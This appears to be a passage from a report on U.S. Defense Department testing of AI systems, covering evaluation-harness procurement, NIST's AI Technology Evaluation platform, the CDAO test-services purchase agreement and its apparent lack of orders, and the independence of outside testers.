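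Simulations also need accurate models of the enemy. DOT&E warned that major rivals are developing weapons faster than the department can produce validated, high-fidelity models of them. Recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community for operational testing.

In March 2026, almost six years after JAIC announced its first harness, the Pentagon asked industry for a new one. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, issued the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The notice said the government would use the harness "across multiple programs", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The harness was to run on unclassified systems, classified clouds and isolated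 networks, and to test new models continuously as they came in.

This request went well beyond scoring images. The harness had to simulate failing communications, attack models automatically and let experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The agencies also wanted it to favor no vendor or design, as Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. Vendors had to propose ways to write benchmarks that resist gaming and to set fair baselines with open models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

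The request fits Pinelis's call for frequent, repeatable tests. It fits her call for early tests less well because a vendor's newly released model is already finished, though the government could still test it before building on it. Simulated network failures cover only a small part of the live, virtual and constructive testing she wanted.

The department's need for a new harness suggests that its earlier tools had not become a common standard for all AI, but not that they had failed. JATIC began with image models, while the new request covered AI agents and teams of people and machines. Vendors had less than two weeks to respond, and a request for proposals is not evidence that a working system will follow.

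The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, launched a smaller platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run on it. The developers never receive the test data, to keep models from being trained on the answers. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

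AITE started with three tests and results from one model. The tests run models that handle both images and text on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's launch announcement (2026). NIST's *AITE FAQ* cautions that users should not expect similar performance on new data or tasks. A good score would therefore be little evidence that a model can find trucks in drone images.

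NIST's platform offers the repeatable scoring that Pinelis called for, but its road map includes no field trials or tests with military crews. The Pentagon could still use a neutral host with hidden data, as NIST does. It would have to run its own version for secret imagery, because NIST's protections cover only controlled unclassified information.

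## Bringing in industry and research centers

Pinelis wanted companies and research centers to do much of the work of building, running and updating shared tools. The Joint AI Center first needed a way to pay them. In February 2021 Pinelis told a webinar that the department had to connect vendors with the troops who could use their technology. Otherwise the technology would fall into the "valley of death", where promising prototypes lose support before they reach users. "That connection is funding and that connection is a contract vehicle", she said, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

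A contract vehicle is a standing arrangement through which offices can buy goods or services. Without one, an office that has money for a test and a company willing to run it must still define the work, invite bids, compare them and award a new contract. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told auditors that contracts under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). If a developer retrains a model every three months, it will have done so eight times during a two-year delay in testing.

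Pinelis also wanted other offices to be able to use the arrangement. Her center had shifted its focus from its own AI products to helping the rest of the department adopt AI. At another event that week, she said the center could achieve scale only through contract vehicles "that others can use as well" (Edwards, 2021). She wanted "the entire spectrum of support", including help automating parts of the testing process.

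### How the purchase agreement works

The center chose a blanket purchase agreement, a standing deal with pre-selected vendors. The government evaluates the vendors once and settles the general terms in advance. It commits money only when an office that needs a test places a call order.

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets out the procedure. For an office outside CDAO, it works roughly like this:

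1. The office describes the work, estimates the cost and finds the money in its own budget.
2. CDAO checks whether the work fits the agreement, and replies within four to five business days.
3. A contracting officer sends the request to every vendor on the list, along with the criteria for choosing a winner. CDAO recommends giving vendors 10 days to respond.
4. The office's staff evaluate the proposals, and the contracting officer places the order.
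5. The office monitors the work and judges the vendor's performance.

CDAO charges no fee and expected an order to take less than 90 days from start to finish, according to its one-page guide, *Test and Evaluation Services*. That would be much faster than two years. But the agreement supplies only the contract vehicle, which is half of the connection Pinelis described, and each office still has to find the funding.

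The services cover nearly every stage of testing. An office can order a dataset, a test harness, an analysis of a model's outputs, a test plan or a trial with users. Vendors can also support operational tests, although the government remains responsible for conducting them. Pinelis's 2021 briefing also listed simulation, adversarial testing and tests for emergent behavior, which is behavior that nobody designed and that appears when the parts of a system interact. These three are missing from both the list in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* (February 2022) and CDAO's one-page guide. Vendors could perhaps still do such work under a broad heading like "testing services", but a buyer relying on either list might not know to ask for it.

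### Seventy-nine vendors and no visible orders

JAIC asked for bids on February 11, 2021. It expected to make 15 to 25 awards and was aiming for July, according to a follow-up article by Edwards (2021). So many companies applied that the government postponed the decision to late November, as it explained in a notice reprinted in SAM Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021). The agreements took effect in late January 2022. In February JAIC announced 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large.

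Public accounts differ on what the agreements are worth. JAIC gave a ceiling of $15 million for each award, and C4ISRNET reported that each of the 79 contracts was worth up to that amount, which would add up to almost $1.2 billion. GovConWire (2022) reported a $249 million agreement with one vendor, Scale AI, which sells data, software and testing for AI. According to CDAO's ordering guide, all 79 vendors share a ceiling of $249,548,124 over five years. The $15 million limit applies to each order, so sixteen orders of the maximum size would nearly reach the shared ceiling.

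The agreement may not have led to any orders. HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks federal contracts, shows $0 committed through it in the entry *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*. Its record for Scale AI's agreement, *W52P1J22A0073*, last modified in April 2025, shows that vendors had used 0% of the shared ceiling.

These records are not conclusive, because trackers can miss orders that agencies keep secret or record under another number, and HigherGov's two entries give different ceilings. But trackers do list some orders of this kind. Sweetspot's *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID)* shows one order, worth $13.9 million, under a sister agreement for preparing data.

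Other evidence points to weak demand. After reviewing its needs for fiscal 2025, the government decided not to admit new vendors that year, according to the program's official page, Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. The Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, has its own contract for testing services. In February 2024, CDAO itself gave Scale AI a one-year contract to create a framework for testing large language models, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Scale AI held one of the 79 agreements, but its HigherGov record shows no order, so CDAO probably bought this work outside that agreement.

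Offices may have stayed away because they had to pay for the tests themselves, or because they preferred vendors they already knew. The long list may also have put them off. If a quarter of the 79 vendors answer a request, somebody has to read about 20 technical proposals, and few offices have anyone qualified to do so. A list of 15 to 25 vendors would have offered less competition but been easier to use.

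Offices can place orders under the agreement until January 26, 2027. CDAO planned to review it for renewal in its final year, and the program page mentions no successor. If the agreement lapses, offices will need another way to buy new work. They may have to go through the General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian agency that buys for much of the government, because executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to consolidate purchasing there. GAO also found that Department of Defense policy did not require officials to record lessons from AI purchases. The department agreed to change this, but unless it does so in time, a successor agreement could repeat the same design before anyone has established why offices didn't use the first one.

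### What research centers add

Pinelis closed her 2021 briefing by saying there is "a very special role" for federally funded research and development centers and university-affiliated research centers. The first are non-profits that the government funds for long-term work, and the second are university laboratories with a similar long-term role in defense. The slides do not define the special role, but they show who was working on what.

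The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded center, was working on sequential test design and on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link test evidence to a claim about a system. It also had a framework for judging whether autonomous systems are effective and trustworthy. MITRE, which runs several federally funded centers, studied how people and machines work together and how to attack AI systems in tests. The university-affiliated Applied Physics Laboratory worked on sequential test design and the test harness. The Joint AI Center listed only itself for system integration, operational testing and the testing of responsible AI.

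This was a sensible division. Better statistical methods are another shared resource that individual programs have little reason to fund, and a company that developed them might keep them to itself. A research center can keep the same team on a problem for years, whereas a vendor's team may disperse when its order ends. Companies are also more willing to show their designs to a center that will not compete with them, which helps when the center evaluates products from several companies.

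Industry is better placed to supply labor and finished software quickly. Many companies can label 100,000 images or adapt a harness to a new cloud, and competition helps keep the price down. Companies also know the most about recent models because they build them. GAO cites a Stanford estimate that nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry.

Government testers know the mission and can access its users and classified data. They can also get help from other agencies. In August 2020, Pinelis credited GSA with helping her team create "automated and repeatable testing" methods (MeriTalk, 2020).

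Officials have to make some decisions themselves, whoever does the technical work. A contractor can measure how often a model misses a rocket launcher, but the government has to decide how many misses to accept and whether to field the system. It also has to decide how to spend public money and which vendors to choose. Federal rules call such tasks inherently governmental, and CDAO requires offices that order through it to complete a worksheet on them. In practice, contractors can easily end up making these decisions. If a contractor chooses the metric, the test conditions and the passing score, the official who signs the approval has little left to decide.

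### How independent are outside testers?

Many of the vendors on the list also sell AI or weapons. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* names Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris, DataRobot and Scale AI among the holders. A company has a reason to be lenient when it tests its own product and harsh when it tests a competitor's, and it may learn the competitor's secrets.

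Scale AI shows how these roles can overlap. When it announced its work on language models for CDAO, it called itself the leading testing partner for frontier AI companies, whose models the Pentagon might want to buy. It also planned to build the Pentagon's benchmarks into its own testing platform, which could make it harder for CDAO to switch suppliers. In August 2025, the company won a $99.5 million Army contract for research and development (Jamison, 2025). None of this shows that Scale AI biased a test, but its income depends on companies whose products it may test and on the Pentagon, which also hires it for other work.

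A tester can also depend on the office that commissions the test. The consulting firm LMI had handled strategic communications for the Joint AI Center since 2019, including messaging for the release of the department's AI strategy, before it won a testing agreement. A firm that helps a client present its work well may hesitate to report problems with that work.

Research centers have less commercial interest in the results. Federal contracting rules require federally funded centers to have no organizational conflicts of interest, and generally prevent them from competing with companies for government work. But these rules do little about dependence on a sponsor. A center that gets most of its budget from one office risks losing funding if it embarrasses that office. A center may also have to evaluate something it helped create, as the Applied Physics Laboratory would if the Pentagon asked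 it to review the test harness.

Government testers can also lack independence. Pinelis said in 2020 that her team worked inside the groups developing the center's products and kept repeating tests "until the product is good enough". This helps developers fix faults early, but testers who have spent months improving a product may find it hard to reject. A separate reviewer is therefore useful, but the department has had fewer since it cut the operational test office in 2025.

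Pinelis's own position raised a similar question, because she held posts at the Joint AI Center and the Applied Physics Laboratory at the same time. The laboratory was working on the center's test resources, so decisions about that work could affect both of her employers. Her briefing gives no sign that she favored the laboratory, which was one of more than a dozen partners. However, the slides do not show how much money each partner received.

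There is a good case for allowing such appointments while AI testers are scarce. A shared post lets the department use a specialist's skills without persuading that person to leave a laboratory for good. The specialist also brings practical knowledge of what the laboratory can do. Federal law generally bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect an outside employer's finances, so someone else should decide what work the laboratory gets and whether it has done that work well. Publishing the arrangement would let outsiders check it.

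The purchase agreement has its own safeguards. Vendors compete for orders, those that lose can complain to an ombudsman, and a vendor can decline a request if it has a conflict of interest. The last safeguard relies heavily on the vendor to recognize the conflict and give up the income.

CDAO's advice on supervising vendors is weaker. In its guide, CDAO tells offices, "Don't inspect the process, just the outputs". This works for many services, such as cleaning, where an office can see the result, but a test produces a score, which is reliable only if the test was done properly. An office that looks only at the report would not notice, for example, that the contractor had put near-identical video frames in both the training and test sets.

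### Judging work the government did not do

Outside testers can reduce the number of experts the government needs, but they can't replace them all. Officials at all five agencies that GAO examined said they had limited access to technical experts. Some said they needed these experts to define requirements and evaluate proposals, and others relied on them to oversee vendors after awarding contracts. The sample was small and GAO did not choose it to represent the whole government, but Project Maven shows the risk of poorly defined requirements. Its early contracts lacked clear ones, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They later added performance metrics and gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products before making larger commitments.

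A ready-made contract does not solve this problem and can make it worse. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract because a new contract would have taken too long, then found it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. An office ordering a military test could make a similar mistake by failing to secure rights to the test data and software. It would then have to return to the same vendor whenever the model changed. CDAO offers buyers expert help with requirements and intellectual property, which lets a few specialists serve many offices.

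The government can also check a contractor's results without repeating the whole test. In its 2025 purchasing guidance, the White House told agencies to use test data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data the system will process in use. Suppose a contractor reports that a model finds 95% of trucks. An official runs the model on 100 trucks from separate flights that neither the contractor nor the developer has seen, and it finds 88. If the true rate under those conditions were 95%, a result of 88 or fewer would occur by chance less than once in 200 such checks. The official would have good reason to reject the report or ask how the contractor's data differed. The check takes little work, but it requires someone in government who can choose 100 representative trucks and understand the contractor's answer.
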